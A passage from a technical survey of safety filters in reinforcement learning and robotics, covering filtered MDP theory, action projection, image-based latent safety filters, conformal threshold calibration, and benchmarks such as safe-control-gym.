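Oh and colleagues need no correction to the gradient, because they treat the filter as part of the world in which the policy learns. When the policy proposes u in state x, the filter executes φ(x, u). The learner observes the resulting reward and next state and records them under its own proposal. This defines a filtered Markov decision process with the transition probabilities and rewards

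P_φ(x′ | x, u) = P(x′ | x, φ(x, u)) and r_φ(x, u) = r(x, φ(x, u)).

In the example, the learner learns from experience that proposing (2, 0) gives a cost of 1, while proposing (2, 0.75) gives a cost of 0.4375 because the filter changes it to (1, 0.75). The learner can find the best safe action without knowing the boundary of the safe action set.

Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes only actions outside S(x), where S(x) comes from the maximal safe set. The filter, the dynamics and the reward must stay the same over time, rewards must be bounded, and every episode must start in the maximal safe set. The machine then stays in that set throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered problem. If a policy's reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then running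 that policy through the same filter on the real machine earns a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

The proof of this last part compares two equations. In the filtered process, the highest achievable value of a state satisfies

V(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] }.

For the best safe policy, the equation is the same except that the maximum covers only the actions in S(x) and φ disappears. A perfect filter never executes an action outside S(x), and it executes any action in S(x) that the policy proposes. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, so the two equations are equivalent. Because γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal. The argument holds for any replacement from S(x), not only the closest safe action.

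Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues' paper among works that present filtering as harmful to performance, but the two results are compatible. The loss in the projection example arises when an algorithm learns as if the machine would execute its proposed actions unchanged. In the filtered process, the learner's estimates already include the correction.

An ordinary algorithm running in the filtered process already computes the corrected stochastic gradient, because it takes the score from the action it proposed and the advantage from what happened afterwards. The gradient becomes biased if the programmer stores the executed action instead of the proposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that this matters for algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their current policy's own choices. Algorithms that can learn from another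 controller's actions may store either action.

The theorem describes where learning ends up if it converges, but not how long that takes. Convergence proofs also require conditions, such as enough exploration, that a neural network trained for a limited time may not meet.

### Two tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the robot drives to a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The robot's observations have 72 numbers in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, too many for a grid, so they trained a neural value function and a backup policy by reinforcement learning.

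They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter directly uses the network's estimate of whether the robot is safe. The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps and uses near-standstill states as the terminal set. They then trained the task policies with SAC for 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task, with five runs per method.

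With the rollout-based filter, the robot had no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered SAC. CPO learned much more slowly, although it caught up in the goal task with longer training.

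In the circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and ended with a higher reward. The theorem doesn't explain the higher reward, since an unfiltered learner could in principle find the same policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helps exploration by preventing the many crashes that come from driving fast near a wall, which leaves more useful data.

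The zero violations were counted only while the task policy was being trained. Training the filter took another 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the goal task. The rollout-based filter also made its predictions in the same simulator the robot drove in. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, because a trained backup policy may fail to recover from some states in the maximal safe set. The experiments therefore show that an approximate filter can work well in two tasks, which the theorem does not establish.

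### Different proposals with the same effect

A filter can make the best policy harder to find even if it leaves the best achievable reward unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies this for filters that project actions onto a convex safe set. It compares a filter in the environment, as in the filtered process, with a filter that forms the last layer of the policy, as in PS2-RL. The best achievable reward is the same for both. For stochastic policies trained with a value function that depends only on the state, as in A2C, the two also produce identical updates.

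The two approaches differ for deterministic policies because of what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, where the filter maps several proposed actions to the same safe action. In the example, it turns (1.5, 0.75), (2, 0.75) and (10, 0.75) into (1, 0.75). With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic, the network that estimates how good each action is, gives all three proposals the same value, so the policy gets no gradient back towards the safe actions. A critic is never perfectly accurate, though, and its errors can leave some gradient for the policy to follow. With the filter in the policy, the matrix M always removes the direction back towards the safe actions from the update. At a corner of the safe action set, M can remove every direction, and the policy gets stuck.

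A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w‖u_s − u‖²,

which grows with the size of the correction. In principle this costs nothing, since the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and never pay. But when the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the direction that M deletes. Designers therefore add the size of the present correction to the training loss instead. Markgraf and colleagues propose a further option, a second critic that predicts all the later penalties that a proposal leads to.

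They tested these methods on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies. The table gives rewards averaged over seven training runs, and values closer to zero are better. For each method with a penalty or an added loss, the table shows the best result from four values of the weight w, which favours those methods somewhat.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With added loss | With second critic |
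|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilizing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment in three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs did not converge. With the better of the two remedies, the filter in the policy did as well or better. However, training took about 3 to 12 times as long, because each update has to compute how the projection changes with the proposal.

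The penalty weight can matter more than the choice between the two arrangements. With A2C on the pendulum, the average reward was −177 without a penalty, −25 with w = 0.5 and −156 with w = 2. In the navigation task, A2C did best without a penalty. A weight of 2 lowered its reward from −19 to −56 and raised the number of filter interventions from 57 to 100 per run. A filter can therefore seriously slow a particular algorithm's learning or make it fail, even where a good filtered policy exists.

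### Conservative filters

Most real filters are conservative. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not cover them, but the comparison of the two maxima works for any fixed set of permitted actions, as long as at least one action is always permitted, so the learner can still reach the best policy that the filter permits. The result by Markgraf and colleagues likewise holds for any convex safe action set, not just the largest.

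Suppose the filter in the example permits only u₁ ≤ 0.5, although actions up to 1 are safe. Projecting (2, 0) now gives (0.5, 0), with a cost of 2.25. An algorithm that takes the filter into account finds (0.5, 1.125), with a cost of 0.98. Training under this filter cannot lower the cost to 0.44, the value for the full safe action set, so the designer would have to enlarge the filter's safe set to reach it.

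### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained without a filter often works badly with one. The policy keeps steering towards the limit and the filter keeps pushing it back, so the machine jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this with a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would break the position limits.

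They made three changes to training with PPO. A predictive filter corrected the actions, a penalty with weight α discouraged corrections, and each episode started from a state for which the filter could find a valid plan. For comparison, they trained other policies without a filter, some with a fixed penalty β for each violation. The table shows the average reward after training, out of a possible 250, with the filter on and with it off. The chattering score measures how quickly the motor commands changed with the filter on.

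| Training | Reward, filter on | Reward, filter off | Chattering | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

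With the filter on, the best filtered policy earned 7% more than the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, but only about 2% more than the best policy trained with a violation penalty. The 2% difference is small compared with the variation in rewards within each method, which was about 14 points. The filter made a much larger difference to safety during training, where the few remaining violations occurred because it used soft constraints. There were no violations in the tests with the filter on.

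Switching the filter off reduced the reward of the α = 1 policy from 214 to 31. Action aliasing may explain this drop. In the two-control example, training under the filter does not favor (2, 0.75) over (10, 0.75), since the filter executes (1, 0.75) in both cases. Without the filter, both proposals are unsafe, and the second has a cost of 73.6 instead of 0.4375. A larger penalty keeps the proposals close to the executed actions, which is why the α = 10 policy had the same average reward with and without the filter.

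A policy can fly well without the filter and still be unsafe. Every method in the experiment violated constraints once the filter was off, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The filter is therefore still needed after training, and the theorem by Oh and colleagues also requires that the same filter stay in place.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each policy. The policy trained with the filter and α = 1 earned a reward of 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty and 312 for the one trained with a violation penalty of 1. The policy trained with the penalty changed its commands more smoothly than the one trained with the filter. The model's largest error was 0.13, but because there were many outliers, the filter allowed only for the average error plus three standard deviations,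 or 0.05. The strict guarantee therefore did not cover every measured error.

### Correcting early to correct less

When a controller can't be retrained, for instance because it comes from another supplier, the filter can look further ahead instead. Suppose the braking car's policy always proposes coasting at 20 m/s, starting 80 metres from the wall. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction at each moment does nothing for the first 40 metres, then brakes at 5 m/s² for four seconds. The squared correction, added up over time, is 5² × 4 = 100. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from the start takes eight seconds and also stops the car at the wall, but reduces the total to 2.5² × 8 = 50.

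Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) build a filter on this principle in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*. They train a neural network W(x) to predict the smallest total of squared corrections that a given controller will still need from state x onwards. The filter then looks for an action u that is close to the controller's proposal u_L and satisfies

W(next state) − W(x) + ‖u − u_L‖² ≤ η + δ.

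Here η is a fixed tolerance, and δ is an excess that the filter may use with a penalty. If W is exact, the left side is zero for the best permitted action and positive for any worse one. The filter also enforces an ordinary barrier condition, with no allowance for violating it. An inaccurate network can therefore cause unnecessary corrections, but it cannot make the filter accept an action that the barrier condition forbids.

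In the tests, a simulated quadrotor had to fly past two spherical obstacles. From one starting point, the controller's first command satisfied the barrier condition, so an ordinary filter left it unchanged. The network predicted that this would increase later corrections by 2.04. The new filter immediately corrected the command by 0.72, which reduced the predicted later corrections by 0.70. Over the whole flight, the total correction fell from 218 to 94, and the smallest distance to an obstacle grew from 6 to 22 centimetres.

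Over 100 starting points, the average total was 200.5 for the ordinary barrier filter and 101.3 for the new one. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead did better still, at 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per decision, compared with 3.3 for the new filter and 0.3 for the ordinary one. The quadrotor was safe and reached its goal in every run. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results do not show how well the network would work with a new layout.

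Autenrieb and colleagues mention another 2026 filter, by Lin and Xu, that uses the curvature of Q to measure distance from the proposal. In the two-control example, such a filter would replace (2, 0) with (1, 0.75), the best safe action, instead of (1, 0). Unlike the filter with the network W, it always leaves safe proposals unchanged.

Both ideas seem most useful for a policy trained without its filter, because a policy trained with the filter can learn to avoid corrections that hurt its performance. Combining W with learning would also raise a new problem, because the network predicts corrections for one fixed controller, and each update to a learning policy would make those predictions less accurate. Autenrieb and colleagues kept the controller fixed in all their tests.

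## Spills and falling blocks: constraints learned from camera images

Most of the filters described so far check a state made up of quantities an engineer chose, such as distance, speed and tilt. Some rules cannot be expressed in such quantities. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but nobody can write "do not spill" as an inequality on the arm's joint angles. Whether the sweets fall out depends on where they lie and how the bag folds, and the robot, which has only camera images, measures neither.

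A person can easily tell from an image that sweets have spilled onto the table, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. If a robot arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even if the current image shows no spill. The constraint set contains all situations without a visible spill, but a filter needs the smaller safe set inside it, which contains only the situations where the arm can still avoid a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, approximate this safe set from images and call the result a latent safety filter.

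### From images to a value function

The method starts with a world model, which has two parts. An encoder compresses the current images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that don't individually stand for quantities such as distance or speed. A transition model predicts the next latent state from z and the robot's action. Both learn from recordings of the robot, so nobody has to write down equations of motion. The latent state had 544 numbers in the simplest experiment and about 98,000 in the one with the bag.

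Next, the designer labels recorded images as safe or failed and trains a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive for the safe ones and negative for the failed ones. The training minimizes

average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe images + average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over failed images.

This sum reaches zero only if every safe image scores at least δ and every failed image at most −δ. Because δ is positive, a classifier that outputs zero everywhere does not minimize the sum.

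The last step uses the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion from the braking car example, with the classifier replacing the distance to the wall and the transition model replacing the equations of motion. A negative value V(z) means that the world model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of a grid to approximate V and to learn a backup policy that chooses the action with the highest value. The practice runs take place in the world model, so the robot does not have to spill anything more during this stage. In the simplest experiment, each run began from a recorded image and ended after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the data.

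For the learning to converge, the recursion needs a discount factor γ:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(next z) }.

Discounting can hide late failures here too. Suppose ℓ is 1 until the failure and −1 when it happens. If failure is certain in n steps, the state's value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away, so the state looks safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) raises γ to 0.9999 during training on its manipulation tasks, which moves that threshold to about 6,900 steps.

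While the robot runs, the backup policy takes over if the predicted next latent state has a value at or below a threshold. Nakamura and colleagues set this threshold at 0.3 or 0.4 instead of zero in their manipulation experiments, which leaves some room for error.

### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

The first test was a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s and must steer around a disc with a radius of half a metre. This problem is small enough to solve on a grid, so the filter could be compared with a nearly exact solution. Using images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its backup policy avoided the disc from 240 of 250 safe starting states. A filter trained by the same method on the car's true position avoided it from 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly.

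In the second test, a simulated arm has to pick up a green block that stands between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. It may touch, push and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function had already marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The table shows the results of 50 runs for each method. The risk critic uses the same world model and classifier but estimates a discounted probability of failure, as the safety critic in *Recovery RL* does.

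| Filter | Block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented nearly half of the failures and still let the arm finish its task. But a block toppled in ten of the 50 runs with the filter, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for an arm handling glasses.

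For the test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random movements around an open bag of Skittles, 150 lifts without a spill, and 150 lifts with one. They then trained a policy to make a specific mistake, using demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. Nothing fell out during the demonstrations because the bag was sealed on the inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

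The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents all these bags similarly, while the transition model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They give no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. Others have since applied the method to walking robots. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a camera-based filter that steers a real Unitree G1 humanoid around obstacles.

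### Escapes that exist only in the model

Errors in a world model carry over to the value function, and some make it too strict. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the simulated car's training data, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn avoids the disc. Errors that make the value function too lenient are more dangerous. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. Because the recursion takes the maximum over all actions, one falsely predicted escape can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable.

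Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar territory as a failure. They train an ensemble of five to ten small networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy, or spread, of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, u is zero, because the spread comes from chance and more data would not reduce it. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is large, which suggests a lack of data. The classifier's output in the recursion is then replaced by

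min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest uncertainty allowed. The backup policy therefore learns to avoid both known failures and predictions that the networks disagree about.

Seo and colleagues choose the threshold ε using recordings held out from training, so that few familiar transitions exceed it. This limits false alarms but does not determine how many unfamiliar transitions the filter catches, because nobody has examples of those in advance.

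Seo and colleagues tested the new filter from 1,000 starting positions in a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of the runs failed. The original latent filter reduced this to 30% and the new one to 20%, with another 8% unfinished. A version that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of data failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished. On a real Jenga tower, the new filter also prevented more collapses than the original. If even the backup action is too uncertain, they recommend that the robot stop and ask for human help.

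An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the same recordings, which included no such zone, so they agreed on a wrong prediction and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. The distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the new images is the prediction error. Their filter draws a ball around the next prediction and uses the lowest value of V inside it. The radius q is a quantile of past errors, capped at a limit set in advance. After each step the filter updates the share of errors that it tries to leave outside the ball:

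α(k+1) = α(k) + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the share by 0.04, which enlarges the next ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Without the cap, about one error in five would exceed the radius over a long run. This result concerns errors of prediction and gives no bound on the number of accidents.

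In 480 runs on a real robot arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements for tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, half of which missed the bin. When the world model's images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, their filter corrected twice as many of the failing movements as the best alternative. The filter takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others. It also becomes more conservative only after an error has appeared, so a sudden change can still cause an accident before it reacts.

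### Choosing the constraint with a picture

Each of these filters learns one definition of failure during training. But a robot that sweeps a table may have to keep crumbs away from a laptop today and a plate tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome.

The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c, and another network, the projector, maps both z and z_c to shorter lists of numbers that keep the information relevant to failure. If the two lists are similar enough, z counts as a failure. During training, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues pick random images from the recordings as constraints, so the value function V(z; z_c) learns to take the constraint as an input. The user controls the size of the forbidden region by labelling pairs of images as "the same failure" or not, and the method computes the similarity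 threshold from these labels.

On the simulated car, one such filter, tested with 50 constraint images, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 94%, compared with 97% for a filter trained for a single constraint. Without the projector, its balanced accuracy fell to 76%, because similarity in the raw latent space does not match what people mean by a similar failure. On a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, the filter kept them outside the forbidden distance more than 98% of the time. It also detected a new forbidden region halfway between two others, which three filters trained for fixed regions all missed.

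The user can choose only among outcomes like those in the world model's training images. The designer also has to define similarity beforehand. In the sweeping task, similarity was based on the distance between objects in the image, so a picture of a spilled drink would not teach this filter to avoid spills.

### What the latent state leaves out

Some facts that matter for safety do not appear in a camera image. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and required the wax to stay below 72°C. A filter trained on ordinary colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. One that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The model trained on colour images detected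 spills after they happened, but beforehand it had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also trained a model on images from both cameras for a robot that has only the colour camera when it runs. This improved safety but made the filter more conservative, because a filter that cannot tell hot wax from warm wax has to lift the pan early in both cases.

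*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies this observation. A latent filter is a function of the latent state and the proposed action, so it classifies an action the same way in any two situations with the same latent state. If the action is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, the filter misclassifies it in one of them, however good the classifier is. A different encoder can fix this if the images differ and the current encoder has dropped the difference, but no encoder can help if the images are identical.

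Mootz and colleagues use recorded transitions to measure how often this happens. Each transition consists of a situation, an action and its outcome. A transition is a hazard if a fixed backup policy can no longer recover after the action, and otherwise it is safe. Two transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

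Suppose one cell contains 8 safe transitions and 2 hazards, a second contains 12 safe transitions and no hazards, and a third contains only 3 hazards. Of the 20 safe transitions, 8 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 40%. To block every hazard, a filter that accepts or refuses whole cells must refuse the first and third. It therefore refuses at least 8 of the 20 safe transitions, or 40%.

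The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. The overlap is this sum divided by the total number of safe transitions. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches the bound, so no higher bound is possible.

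The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be zero if every transition had its own cell, and 100% if all transitions shared one cell that included a hazard. A single hazard among 800 safe transitions also counts as much as 800 hazards would. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing encoders on the same data with equally fine cells than as an absolute figure. The bound does not apply to a trained classifier, which can label transitions in the same cell differently.

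### Setting the threshold

The filters that Mootz and colleagues run on the robot use a trained classifier to give each action a danger score, and refuse any action whose score reaches a threshold τ. They set τ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how good the classifier is. They collected the scores of 598 hazards not used for training, each from a different recorded episode. For a tolerated miss rate of δ = 0.02, they multiplied 599 by 0.02, rounded down to 11, and took the 11th smallest score as τ.

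If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 598, its score is equally likely to have any of the 599 ranks. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11, which has a probability of at most 11/599, or 1.8%. When the filter rejects the hazard, the backup policy keeps the machine recoverable if the machine was already recoverable.

This guarantee leaves several gaps:

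- It applies to each hazard separately. If a planner proposes ten hazards and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 18%.
- It is an average over all kinds of hazard, so the filter may miss one rare kind far more often.
- The calibration hazards came from random actions, while a planner chooses its actions deliberately, so the new hazards may not come from the same source.
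- It sets no limit on refusals. A filter that refuses everything satisfies it.

### Where to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used both tools to compare three ways of building a latent filter. A planner pushes a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but the block appears only in the images. The backup policy brakes. In the first design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier takes its latent state as input. In the second, the labels also help train the world model. In the third, the labels train a separate, small encoder instead of the world model, and this encoder's latent state has just 20 numbers.

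They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. All three filters in the table use the threshold for δ = 0.02.

| | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
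| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The first world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was in every image. The model was trained to predict the next latent state accurately, which it could do without representing the block. The filter still kept to its overall miss rate because most hazards involved walls, but it missed about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused.

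With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without any filter. The share of runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended at the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, partly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The overlap correctly predicted which filter would refuse the fewest safe actions, but not by what margin. The first design has an overlap of 96%, yet its trained classifier refused only 30% of the safe actions. The refusal rate also depends on how well the classifier learns. A classifier given the full state, including the block's exact position, had all the information it needed but still refused 26%, more than the classifier on the separate encoder. At a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the three designs refused almost equally few safe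 actions. The comparison covers one maze and one kind of world model, so it is not yet clear how far the advantage of a separate encoder extends.

### Text in place of images

The same construction can use text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as both the value function and the backup policy for agents built on other language models. In a simulation where the agent steers a vehicle from written descriptions, their model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it drove by itself. The best of five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 achieved 40%, and a controller with access to the true state achieved 85%. In a shopping task with a 50-dollar limit, their model kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting points, as did GPT-4o. When it advised a simulated driver, the share of safe arrivals rose from 45% to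 64%. The proof that recoverable states form a safe set has no counterpart here, because the filter never verifies that its backup policy will work. In the driving task, it detected only 56% of the actions from which that policy went on to fail. Training also requires a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open problem for many tasks that such agents perform, and the definition of failure is again fixed in advance.

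## How safe-set methods are tested

Most of the evidence for the filters described so far comes from tests their developers designed, each with its own machine, task and disturbances. This makes results hard to compare, since two filters may both have zero violations under very different conditions. Research groups in Toronto and Munich have each built a benchmark that runs competing methods under the same conditions.

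### One simulator for two research communities

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated tasks for control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers. A cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane each have to hold a position or follow a path. Unlike Safety Gym, the simulator supplies the equations of motion and the constraints as formulas, which a predictive or barrier filter needs. Testers can also change a quadrotor's mass or the pole's length, add noise to commands and measurements, and apply outside forces. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options may make it more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving controllers from simulation to real robots.

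The first results compared controllers that started with very different information. GP-MPC, a predictive controller that corrects its model with a Gaussian process, started with a model that overestimated the machine's parameters by 150%. PPO and SAC, two reinforcement learning algorithms, had no model. They needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's untrained performance, and GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the initial model, even though it was wrong.

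The measure of safety was the fraction of time the machine violated a constraint. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and a barrier filter with a learned correction needed far fewer training examples to reduce violations than PPO with a safety layer, the one-step correction that Dalal and colleagues proposed. After training, all three were about equally safe, so the ranking reflects only how much data each method needs.

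The robustness ranking depended on the disturbance. RAP, which trains its policy against an adversary that disturbs the commands, performed well with noisy commands but less well with a pole of a different length. GP-MPC and a standard linear controller performed better than the model-free methods with the changed pole, but no better with the noise. Yuan and colleagues also warn that such comparisons are meaningful only if each method has been carefully tuned.

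### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to keep a policy's actions safe. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a failsafe controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. All three used the same safe set, computed in advance, so a larger set cannot explain differences between them.

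Krasowski and colleagues used a pendulum and a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and trained five algorithms ten times in each configuration. The table shows quadrotor results for three of the algorithms, averaged over 30 episodes after training. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages show how often the filter changed the action.

| Method | TD3 | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions |
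|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 (12%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| Replacement, failsafe controller | −0.26 (5%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) |
| Projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

No filtered policy violated a constraint. Without a filter, TD3 and continuous PPO had violation rates of 0.95 and 0.94, but discrete PPO had no violations and the best reward in its column. Testing that policy only after training would not have shown a need for a filter, although Krasowski and colleagues report that the unfiltered algorithms violated constraints during training.

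Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms, but the ranking changed with the algorithm. Of the filtered methods, masking was the best for TD3 and the worst for continuous PPO. Its continuous version works well only if the safe action set is close to a box, which may explain the mixed results. The table has no percentages for masking because they measured its interventions by the volume of the safe action set. On the pendulum task, most methods earned nearly the same reward, and even the unfiltered policies had no violations after training.

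Projection usually picks an action on the edge of the safe action set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the safe set can become so small that a tiny numerical error leaves the optimizer without a solution. A constant penalty for each intervention helped in some cases. For discrete PPO with projection, the penalty cut the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24.

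### What each measure leaves out

Violations, interventions and reward are only some of the quantities that researchers report.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | Steps or episodes that break a rule while the policy learns | Failures during earlier training of the filter itself |
| Violations in deployment | The same, once the policy is fixed | Near misses, and conditions absent from the test |
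| Share of the maximal safe set | How much of the largest safe set the filter lets the machine use | Whether the task ever needs the missing states |
| Share of states where the filter stays inactive | States in which the proposed action passes unchanged | How large the corrections are elsewhere |
| Size of corrections | The distance between proposed and executed actions | Whether a correction harms the task |
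| Task reward | How well the machine does its job | How close it came to an accident |
| Solver failures | Steps at which the optimizer finds no valid action in time | What the machine does at those steps |
| Computing time | The time needed for each decision | Work done in advance and, in an average, rare slow decisions |

Researchers can compute the share of the maximal safe set only for machines with few state variables, because it requires a nearly exact solution for comparison. For camera-based filters, the overlap between safe and hazardous transitions is a partial substitute. The share of states where the filter stays inactive depends on the policy as well as the filter, so a comparison has to use the same policy throughout, as the hallway experiment did.

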